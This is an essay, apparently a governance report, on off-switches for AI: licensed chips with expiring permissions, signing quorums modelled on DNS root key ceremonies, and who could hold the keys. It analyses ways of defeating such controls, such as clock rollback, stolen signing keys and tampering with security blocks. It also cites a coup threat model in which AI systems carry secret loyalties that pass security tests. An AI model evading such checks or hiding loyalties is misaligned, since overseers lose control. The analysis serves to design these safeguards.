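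Imitations can be much weaker than the original. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found later in 2023 that imitations picked up the original's style much better than its factual knowledge. More and better examples can narrow the gap. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported large gains in reasoning after training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own model R1. A developer that discovers an imitator can close the imitator's accounts to stop it from collecting more answers, but cannot withdraw the answers already given or the model trained on them.

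A copy that runs only on licensed chips comes closest to a revocable key. If the weights were encrypted so that only particular chips could decrypt them, and those chips needed a current operating licence, the licence issuer could stop the copy by declining to renew, without having to find the file. But the chips' owner has a strong incentive to attack them and needs to extract the decrypted weights only once. After that, the issuer could stop the model only if every chip capable of running it required a licence, including the many accelerators already in use that don't.

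## Shutdown by command and shutdown by lapsed permission

There are two ways to shut down an AI system that somebody else is running. One is to send a stop command, which has to reach the machines and take effect. The other is to let the machines run only with a permission that expires, and then withhold its renewal. The system keeps running if a stop command is lost, but it stops if a renewal is lost.

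California Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill's definition covered training and the copies and derivatives of the model that the developer controlled, but not a stolen copy on someone else's server. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, companies operating computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. The bill would thus have given a single company control of each shutdown mechanism, which would have worked only on machines under that company's control.

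Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects stop commands for a similar reason. No "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He instead proposes a dead man's switch, which lets the chip work only as long as new authorisations keep arriving.

A quorum also has opposite effects in the two designs. If three governments must all agree before a stop command takes effect, any one of them can keep the system running by refusing. If all three must agree to renew the system's permission to run, any one of them can stop it by refusing.

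A 3-of-3 rule for renewal gives each government the same power to stop the system as a 1-of-3 rule for a stop command. The rules differ when a government is absent, undecided or cut off from the network, because its silence stops the system only under the renewal rule.

### Expiry in the root zone

The root zone depends on permission that expires. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures already prepared would run out within months and validating resolvers would begin to reject answers. The crypto officers could cause this only if at least five of the seven at each site stayed away, because either site can hold the ceremony.

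DNSSEC signatures expire so that an attacker cannot keep using an old one, and nobody designed the expiry as a way to control the internet. The operators treat a general lapse as a disaster. ICANN avoided one in 2020 by holding a key ceremony with only its own staff in the room.

The DNS also allows two workarounds that would defeat the purpose of an AI off-switch. ICANN can drill open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers, and resolver operators can switch off validation. A licence meant to stop chips against their owner's wishes would be useless if the owner could skip the check. The root key's record since 2010 is good evidence that a quorum can keep renewing a permission on time, but it doesn't show that a quorum would refuse when it should, or that the machines would then stay off, because neither has ever happened.

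### One signature for every chip

The proposal most similar to the root zone's arrangement comes from *d/acc* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He suggests putting a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware so that the hardware keeps running only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare.

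Buterin would prefer to rely on legal liability for AI harms and would turn to this scheme only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He argues that developers would lose little until somebody used the switch, and that a limit on hardware should remain effective as methods change because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of technology. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

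The same signatures would work on every device, so the signatories could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin regards this as a strength because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and would soon gain exemptions from a shutdown enforced only by law.

Shutdown by lapsed permission is mechanically very similar to the root key. A few parties sign a small public message, and any number of machines can check it. Copying the signature does no harm because every machine is supposed to use the same one, whereas copying would defeat a permit for a single training run. The message might contain only a date, so the signatories could check it at a glance. They would still have to decide whether the world's AI hardware should run for another week, which is a judgement that no crypto officer has to make.

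A resolver checks expiry dates against its own clock, which its operator has no reason to falsify. The owner of an AI chip could turn the clock back during a pause and reuse an old signature, so the chip would need a clock that the owner could not reset. Alternatively, the signatories could number the signatures, and each chip could accept each number once, for a week's worth of computation. But a chip that had been switched off for 20 weeks would have 20 unused signatures, so its owner could run it for 20 weeks after the signatories had stopped signing. Buterin does not say which method he would use.

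### A licence for each chip

In offline licensing, each chip gets its own licence, which its owner can deliver on a storage device, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which a graphics processor falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar service, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor after purchase.

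If chips ran at 1% speed once their permission lapsed, a training run that normally takes a week would take almost two years. A data centre with 100,000 of these slowed chips would still have the capacity of 1,000 normal ones, so the restriction would rule out the largest projects but allow many smaller ones.

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is the quickest way to introduce licences. Petrie's earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would disable chips that lack a current licence from a regulator. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* agrees that this would be easy to introduce but rates its resistance to tampering as low. It suggests giving each chip a budget of calculations,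 normally approving renewals automatically, and refusing them only in cases such as a chip that has moved to a prohibited country.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand an attacker with a laboratory. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs some simple but necessary job, such as directing data left or right, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
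2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

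The random number makes old licences useless, so the block needs no clock. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. A block takes up about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie would also vary the blocks so that breaking one signature method would not unlock the chip. Some would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 secret bits known to the authority. Each licence would have to contain a random selection of 50 of them. After five years of monthly renewals and restarts, the licences might have revealed half the stored bits, so an attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits needed. At one attempt a second, trying all the combinations would take about a year.

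A human quorum could not sign a separate licence for every block. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An automatic service would have to sign them, much as Verisign signs the root zone's daily records. A quorum could meet once a week to activate the service for the following week. If the quorum refused, the chips would stop some time later.

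Individual licences also let the authority refuse permission selectively. It could disable a stolen shipment without affecting anyone else, which Buterin's scheme cannot do, but it could also disable the chips of one company or one country. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between a switch that can punish a single violator and one that nobody can use against a rival without shutting down everyone's chips.

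### How close these designs are

Ansari classes off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He also doubts that the small blocks have room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that such protection needs considerable space. He thinks no state could economically alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a state might weaken a whole production run by corrupting the design or the factory.

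*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why progress on such chips is likely to be slow. The same chip has to run the AI work and enforce the restrictions on it, so a manufacturer that wants stronger security may have to delay or redesign the entire product, which goes against its commercial interests.

The tamper-proof enclosures that Petrie and colleagues proposed got a little further. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, reports that the work received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated later that month. The article found no active projects since then. Counting from early 2026, it estimates that fully tamper-proof hardware would take three to seven years to develop and another three to five to install at major data centres. This gives a date between 2032 and 2037, assuming that there is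 substantial funding and that chip makers cooperate, neither of which the article expects soon. Equipment that only reveals tampering, fitted to existing machines and backed by inspections, might be in wide use between 2029 and 2033.

Legislators have focused on tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says these could include regular location checks through a server. Such checks would help detect smuggling but would not stop a smuggled chip from working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats full licensing as a future option if the risks come to justify it or the chips go to less trusted buyers.

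### Accidental halts

A system that stops when a signature is missing will sometimes stop by mistake. Suppose each of three signatories has an independent 1% chance of missing a given week's signature because of a technical fault, a lost credential or an internal dispute. All three then sign about 97% of the time. The chance of 52 such weeks in a row is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so a 3-of-3 rule has about a 79% chance of accidentally halting the system at least once in a year.

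Under a 2-of-3 rule, permission lapses only if at least two signatories miss the same week. The probability of this is about 0.03% in any week and 1.5% over a year. The drawback is that no single party can stop the system.

| Signatures needed each week | Refusals needed to stop | Chance of an accidental halt within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.2% |

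Under a 3-of-3 rule with weekly renewals, keeping the risk of an accidental shutdown to 1% a year means each signatory can miss only about one week in 300 years. No institution can promise this, so a scheme that lets any one party stop the system must allow for some late or missed signatures.

The simplest form of slack is a grace period. If the signatories renewed every week but each signature lasted two weeks, the system would halt only if two consecutive renewals failed. On the same assumptions, the annual risk under 3 of 3 would fall from 79% to about 4%, or to about 0.1% if signatures lasted three weeks. These figures are optimistic, because a signatory that misses one week because of a cyberattack or a war may well miss the next two.

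A grace period also delays a deliberate stop. If signatures lasted three weeks and were renewed weekly, the chips would keep running for two to three weeks after a party decided to refuse renewal. That delay might be acceptable if risk were building slowly, but not if an AI system were already attacking other computers. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or send licences by satellite or courier.

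The root zone's operators have slack because signatures are made in advance. AI signatories could do the same by signing 13 weekly messages at one meeting and giving them to a custodian, who would release one each week. Accidental halts would become very rare, but the signatories could no longer stop the chips by refusing to meet. Shutdown would again depend on a command, because they would have to order the custodian to withhold the remaining signatures. A custodian who disobeyed could keep every chip running for the rest of the quarter. Advance signing is impossible with Petrie's blocks, because nobody can sign a random number that a chip has not yet generated.

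### Attacks on the switch

A switch that can turn off essential equipment is an obvious target. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines this problem in electricity meters that suppliers can turn off remotely. Britain was planning to replace its 47 million meters with such meters, mainly so that suppliers could move customers who did not pay to prepaid electricity, according to the post that announced the paper. The paper describes an attacker who takes over the central control system, orders every meter to cut the supply and then changes the meters' keys so that the company cannot turn them on again. Electricians would have to bypass the meters house by house, and some homes would have no power for weeks.

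Expiring licences would make one version of this attack harder. A thief with the signing key could halt all the chips at once if they obeyed stop commands, but could only keep them running if they depended on licences. To halt them, an attacker would have to destroy the key, block the delivery of licences or prevent the signatories from signing, and the defenders would have until the current licences expired to respond. Anderson and Fuloria proposed a similar delay for meters, about fourteen days' notice before a switch to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect.

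Under a 3-of-3 rule, though, the attacker needs to destroy only one signatory's key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research's election failed this way when one of three trustees accidentally lost a key. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, which protect against loss but give a thief more places to search.

If the keys were stolen, repair would be harder than it is for the root key. Resolvers can learn a new trust anchor from signed data, but Petrie's blocks have the public key permanently wired into their circuits. A thief could therefore issue valid licences for the life of those chips. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and by requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

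Anderson and Fuloria suggested building two keys into every meter, one for normal use and a backup that the authorities would keep in a vault. Chips could have a spare key too, but they would need permanent memory to record that the first key was no longer valid.

They also suggest rate limits. The regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand changes of control over meters a day, which would limit the damage from a stolen key. Licences for AI chips could likewise expire on different days, so that an attack on the signatories would stop 5% of the chips each day instead of all of them overnight. But a genuine emergency stop would then take 20 days.

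### Pressure from one signatory

Each party that can stop the system can use that power to bargain. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a government could demand trade concessions in return for its next signature. It would not have to attack anyone or break into anything, and it could blame the missing signature on a technical fault. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would refuse to accept such leverage over their infrastructure. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a frequent model for AI proposals, has no power to switch off a country's reactors.

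Buterin's all-or-nothing rule is a partial answer, since a government that blocked the signatures would halt its own chips too. This deters a country less if it has little AI industry to lose, and less still if it has secretly stockpiled unlicensed chips. Individual licences would remove the deterrent, because a signatory could object to renewing its rivals' licences without putting its own at risk.

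A 2-of-3 or 5-of-7 rule prevents blackmail by a single party, but it also prevents a party that alone has noticed a danger from stopping the system. Whether to use such a rule depends on whether a needless halt or a missed one would be worse. If a needless halt would set work back a few days and a missed halt could be catastrophic, it may be reasonable to let any one party stop the system and to accept some blackmail. But if hospitals and power companies depended on the chips, a needless halt could itself kill people.

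ICANN can drill open its officers' boxes in an emergency because everyone wants the root zone to be signed. With AI chips, a party might refuse to sign, and any emergency procedure that let the other two replace an absent signatory would also let them replace one that had refused. The 3-of-3 rule would then become 2 of 3.

### Hospitals and other dependants

A halt would affect people who had nothing to do with the dangerous system. The data centres that train models also run services that doctors, banks and emergency dispatchers use. Buterin's scheme cannot exempt these services, even for hospitals, because it depends on exemptions being impossible. SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

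RAND's fallback to 1% is gentler than Petrie's blocks, which make the chip useless when the allowance runs out. If speed fell in proportion, a program that needs half a second to examine an X-ray would need 50 seconds, which most hospitals could tolerate. A chatbot that normally writes 50 tokens a second would write one every two seconds. A cloud company could also reserve its remaining capacity for hospitals, although people would have to agree on the order of priority before the emergency.

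The work on electricity meters suggests other ways to soften a halt. Some prepayment meters have a red button that releases an extra 20 kilowatt-hours when the credit runs out. A chip could have a similar small reserve, enough to save files and move urgent services elsewhere. Anderson and Fuloria also advised against using the switch to reduce demand during shortages. They suggested that the supplier instead raise the price from 15 pence to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours and let customers decide what to turn off. A high charge for computing during a partial pause would similarly keep the most valuable services running, but it would also favour the richest developers, the ones a pause is meant to restrain.

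### Chips outside the scheme

Signatories can stop only chips that check for signatures, and the accelerators already in use don't check. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists several remedies. Governments could require a firmware update, add hardware to old machines, replace the chips at major data centres, or ban the production of unlicensed chips and wait for the old ones to go out of use. A firmware update is the fastest of these remedies, but also the easiest for an owner to undo.

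The wait might be shorter than it seems, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If lapsed chips fell to 1% of their performance, about 91% of the world's AI computing power would have to be under licence to achieve Buterin's minimum cut of 90%. If every new chip needed a licence from a certain date and the doubling continued, the old chips' share of computing power would halve every ten months and reach 9% after just under three years. A 99% cut would require licences on practically every chip.

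Even then, the old chips would still work. A pause three years into the scheme would leave the world with roughly the computing power it had when the scheme began, which was enough to train the leading models of that time. By then, developers would also have learned to do more with that power. A stolen copy of a model, which nobody can take back, would keep running on those chips even if every signatory refused. Buterin calls the hardware pause a stopgap for a similar reason. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

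## Who holds the shares and who can check them

Designs for locked weights and licensed chips describe the mechanism in much more detail than they describe the people who would operate it. ICANN had to find such people for the root key in 2010 and has since replaced most of them.

### How ICANN chooses the holders

ICANN calls the crypto officers and recovery key shareholders Trusted Community Representatives. In 2010 it asked for volunteers and chose 21, plus 14 reserves. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce, which oversaw ICANN's work on the root zone until 2016. The current rule excludes people from PTI, ICANN and Verisign, but it no longer mentions the department and does not bar government employees in general.

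IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, last revised in 2017, sets out how representatives are chosen. Anyone can submit a statement of interest. When a place becomes vacant, IANA searches the statements on file for people of integrity and sound judgement who understand the DNS, and it tries to keep a mix of countries and backgrounds. Strong technical knowledge is not the main factor. Candidates must pass a background check. The work is unpaid, although representatives can claim travel costs and a stipend. IANA publishes the name and country of everyone it selects but keeps its deliberations private, so the operator chooses the people who check its work and does not have to explain its choices.

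Crypto officers have no fixed term. IANA may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony for a year and may retire one who has served more than five years. It retires at most one officer per ceremony for long service, to keep experienced people. Recovery key shareholders can stay indefinitely. According to IANA's public list of holders, *Trusted Community Representatives*, 11 of the 14 officers serving in November 2026 had started in 2022 or later. Only four of the original 21 holders remained, three of them shareholders.

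One of the original officers, Carlos Martinez Cagnazzo, stepped down in May 2025. His *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* (2025) describes the ceremony as technical on the surface but "almost ritualistic", an occasion for the internet community to strengthen trust in the system. He was also chief technology officer of LACNIC, and another officer, George Michaelson, works for its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APNIC. Both registries get their blocks of internet addresses from IANA. The affiliation rule covers the organisations that run the root zone but not their customers. This omission matters little for the root key, since neither registry would gain from a false signature, but it would matter more if an AI developer's largest customer held a share in the control of its model.

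### Presence without judgement

A crypto officer writing for APNIC explains that officers check the seals and serial numbers on the bags and watch every step, while ICANN staff do the signing. The officers supply their credentials and afterwards attest that the staff followed the script, but they do not judge the contents of the root zone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) assigns all critical decisions about ICANN's DNSSEC operations to a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives. Officers can object during a ceremony and suggest improvements at the review that follows, but they have no vote on the committee and do not make the rules of custody.

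ICANN cannot hold a normal ceremony without credential holders, so it has to invite them. An observer without a credential might not hear about a meeting until it was over. A credential is therefore useful even to someone who never expects to refuse to take part.

This arrangement would come under much more strain if the officers made contested decisions. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model. A month's delay would cost it $600 million, while bribing three of seven officers with $5 million each would cost $15 million, or 2.5% as much. The developer could also influence officers legally, by offering them jobs or funding their employers. If the developer had IANA's power to retire officers after five years, it could wait and replace those who had refused.

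Fixed, non-renewable terms, salaries from a fund outside the developer's control and a ban on working for the industry afterwards would all reduce this pressure. The rules could also require the officers to confirm only that three named evaluators had finished their tests and signed the results, rather than judge whether a model is safe. That would be close to what a crypto officer does now, but the developer would then pressure the evaluators instead.

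### What outsiders can inspect

Members of the public can apply to attend a root ceremony, but the room holds only a few. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) advises them to read the draft script first. Everyone else can watch the broadcast and later compare it with the logs, the audit footage and the published software. According to IANA, the April 2026 programme included destroying two old hardware security modules as well as the quarterly signing.

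Maintenance receives less public attention. Staff open the safes for it in separate administrative ceremonies. Auditors examine these to the same standard, and available officers may attend. After the lock failure in El Segundo, which happened during one of these ceremonies, Davies said in 2020 that ICANN would make them more transparent.

An independent accounting firm also examines the root key system every year, as IANA's *Audit Programs* explains. The firm reports under SOC 3, a standard format for public reports on an organisation's controls. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth audit in a row without exceptions, for the period to 30 November 2025. An audit exception is different from an exception to the ceremony script. Staff may depart from the script as long as witnesses see the departure and somebody records it, and small departures are common.

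Sixteen consecutive annual audits must include the one for 2020, when ICANN staff performed every role in the room. The staff were following the rules as they then stood, because ICANN's committee had revised the practice statement on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that an operator keeps its own rules, but the operator may be able to change those rules. In Verisign (2026), auditors of the zone-signing key give "reasonable assurance" about Verisign's controls during 2025 and warn that changed conditions could make those controls inadequate later.

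An AI developer could pass the same kind of audit. If its policy required two employees to approve every access to a model's weights, the auditor could sample the records and confirm that two employees had approved each access, without having to consider whether two were enough.

### Two sites in one country

Both root key sites are in the United States, partly because ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) required PTI to be an American-owned California corporation, keep its primary operations in the country and have at least two sites there.

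The US government could use this to try to misuse the key, by ordering staff to sign something or by seizing a site. Whoever controlled a site would have its modules and the officers' cards, and PTI publishes the PIN. The government could instead try to stop the signing by closing the sites or refusing visas.

Officers who live abroad are harder for the United States government to compel but easier for it to keep out of the country. In 2020, three of the seven officers for Culpeper lived in the United States. By November 2026, only one of Culpeper's seven did, and none of El Segundo's seven did. If the United States stopped admitting foreign officers, neither site could assemble a normal quorum.

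*A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* (Michaelson, 2025) raised this problem with ICANN. Michaelson praised ICANN's staff but asked for a formal public review of whether to also keep the key outside the United States, and suggested Geneva or Singapore. ICANN could repeat its pandemic procedure if officers could not enter the country, but he thought routine use of smaller quorums would reduce trust in it. *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (Hawker, 2025), a post to a network operators' mailing list, urged others to support moving one site to Singapore or Switzerland and pointed out that the contract would have to change first.

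The review team decided that the location of the modules was outside its remit and promised to pass the comment on, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025). ICANN's Board approved the team's four recommendations that September. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* reports that work has also begun on two comments in the team's final report. One of them is probably Michaelson's.

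Moving a site would solve only part of the problem. Either site can sign for the whole root zone, so with one in Virginia and the other in Geneva, neither government could stop the signing by closing the site on its territory. But each government would have a complete copy of the key on its territory, and either could misuse it without the other. A third site would add another copy to protect. Davies also pointed out that with more sites, each would sit unused longer between ceremonies, which would give intruders more time.

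ICANN's main protection against a seizure is that it would probably notice and could then replace the key. If its sites were closed, it could rely on signatures it had already prepared and could hold a ceremony with only its own staff. Both protections depend to some extent on official goodwill. In 2020, when the company that housed the sites might have shut them, ICANN was discussing with the US government whether the government could issue special guidance to keep them accessible.

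### The freedom to adopt another trust anchor

Resolver operators have a further safeguard, because nobody can force them to trust ICANN's key. Wessels and Arends list the files in which common resolver programs store their trust anchors, and an administrator can edit those files. If a government took control of the root key, operators could in principle remove it and install a key from an organisation they trusted more.

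They would need that organisation to sign the root zone's key set. If Verisign cooperated, the zone could carry signatures from both keys, and each resolver could check the signature from the key it trusted. Otherwise, the new organisation would have to sign and distribute its own copy of the zone. Millions of devices would also need the new trust anchor, and the planned change of October 2026 did not reach some of them despite almost two years of preparation. If ICANN itself appointed another operator, the change would be more orderly, because the new operator would bring its equipment to a root ceremony and take over through an ordinary rollover.

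A mass departure is therefore unlikely, but the possibility gives ICANN a reason to keep its custody credible. The same freedom would defeat most AI controls. If owners of licensed chips could choose which authority's signature to accept, they would choose a lenient authority or sign their own licences. Petrie's blocks prevent this because the authority's public key is wired into them. Chip owners therefore could not abandon an authority that became corrupt, so somebody else would have to hold it accountable.

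### Candidates for holding AI keys

The table compares the likeliest holders. The entries are rough judgements, and much would depend on the country and the contract.

| Holder | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Exposure to compulsion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Highest | Severe, since the company pays them and can dismiss them | High, from the employer and its home government | Minutes |
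| Company board | Mixed, and dependent on what executives report | High, since directors have duties to the company and may own shares | High, from the home government and investors | Hours to days |
| Auditors | Strong on procedures, weaker on AI | Moderate to high, since the company usually pays the fee | Moderate, from courts and regulators | Days to weeks |
| National regulator | Varies, since companies pay specialists more | Moderate, since it may want the domestic industry to succeed | High, from its own government | Days to months, or hours with staff on call |
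| Foreign government | Strong in a few countries | High if it is a rival | Low under the developer's national law, but open to diplomatic pressure | Days to months |
| International body | Depends on the staff its members provide | Mixed, since members have competing interests | Spread across its members, though the host country controls access | Weeks to months, unless members delegate the decision |

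Legal authority alone may not make a holder independent. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Most employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board had agreed to step down. Directors with a cryptographic veto over a model would have faced the same pressure from employees and investors.

Company staff are the only candidates in the table who could approve routine access to weights at any hour. Regulators and international bodies are better suited to rare decisions that can wait, such as whether to unlock a new model. An auditor could be a useful witness to either kind of decision, but most audits happen after the event, and an auditor who approved an act would later have to audit their own approval.

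A quorum could combine several kinds of holder, as long as no single organisation employed enough of them to act alone. The rule might require one signature from the company, one from a regulator and one from a foreign or international body. Each of the three could authorise several people to sign, so that one illness would not block a decision, but any of the three could still veto a decision by refusing to sign.

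### What outsiders have been given

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

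Neither arrangement, as announced, gives an outsider a technical veto, meaning a key or signature without which a model would not run. Cloud companies that host a developer's models can switch off the machines, but only because they own them, and the developer is their customer. Embedded evaluators are more like the crypto officers, since both act as witnesses. The evaluators may learn far more than an officer, since they can question staff and examine models over months. But a developer could open its weights without telling them, whereas ICANN would have to drill into boxes to hold a ceremony without its officers. Giving the evaluators one of the credentials needed for rare acts, such as sending weights to a new data centre, would guarantee that they knew about each one, even if they had no right to refuse.

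### A guard against seizing power

One argument for shared control is that the people who run AI projects could use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. Today, anyone seizing power needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that obstacle would disappear.

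The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems they sell to the army or the government, and the systems could pass every security test before acting on those loyalties. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy. The paper's recommended remedies include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and access to advanced systems for several groups instead of one.

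A quorum would help most against exclusive access. If a company's chief executive could not start an unrestricted copy of a model without signatures from a regulator and an outside evaluator, at least two more people would have to join the plot or fail to notice it. Any change to who can command a military system could also require a quorum's approval. A quorum would do little against secret loyalties, because the holders would see the fingerprint of a model that had passed its tests and would approve it.

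The holders' independence also depends on who appoints them. If a president could dismiss the regulator, direct the intelligence services and order the company to comply, signatures from all three would represent one person's decision. Holders who answered to a legislature, a court or another country would be a stronger check on a president, but they would be slower and might have aims of their own.

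Critics can object that this replaces one small group with another. Under a 3-of-7 rule, three holders could approve a use of the model that the other four opposed. Raising the threshold would let smaller groups veto a use, and vetoes are hard to remove. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have held theirs since 1945, and removing them would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five must ratify.

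A veto is still less dangerous than sole control, because someone who can only refuse cannot order an AI system to attack anyone. The difference shrinks as more depends on the system. If a country's hospitals, banks and army ran on one model, a holder who could stop it might get almost anything by threatening to do so. Crypto officers don't have this leverage, since ICANN can work around a refusal. An AI veto would need some other limit, such as a term that ends without the holder's consent or a legislature that can override the holder after a fixed delay. But whoever wanted to misuse the system would then try to control the legislature or the next appointments.
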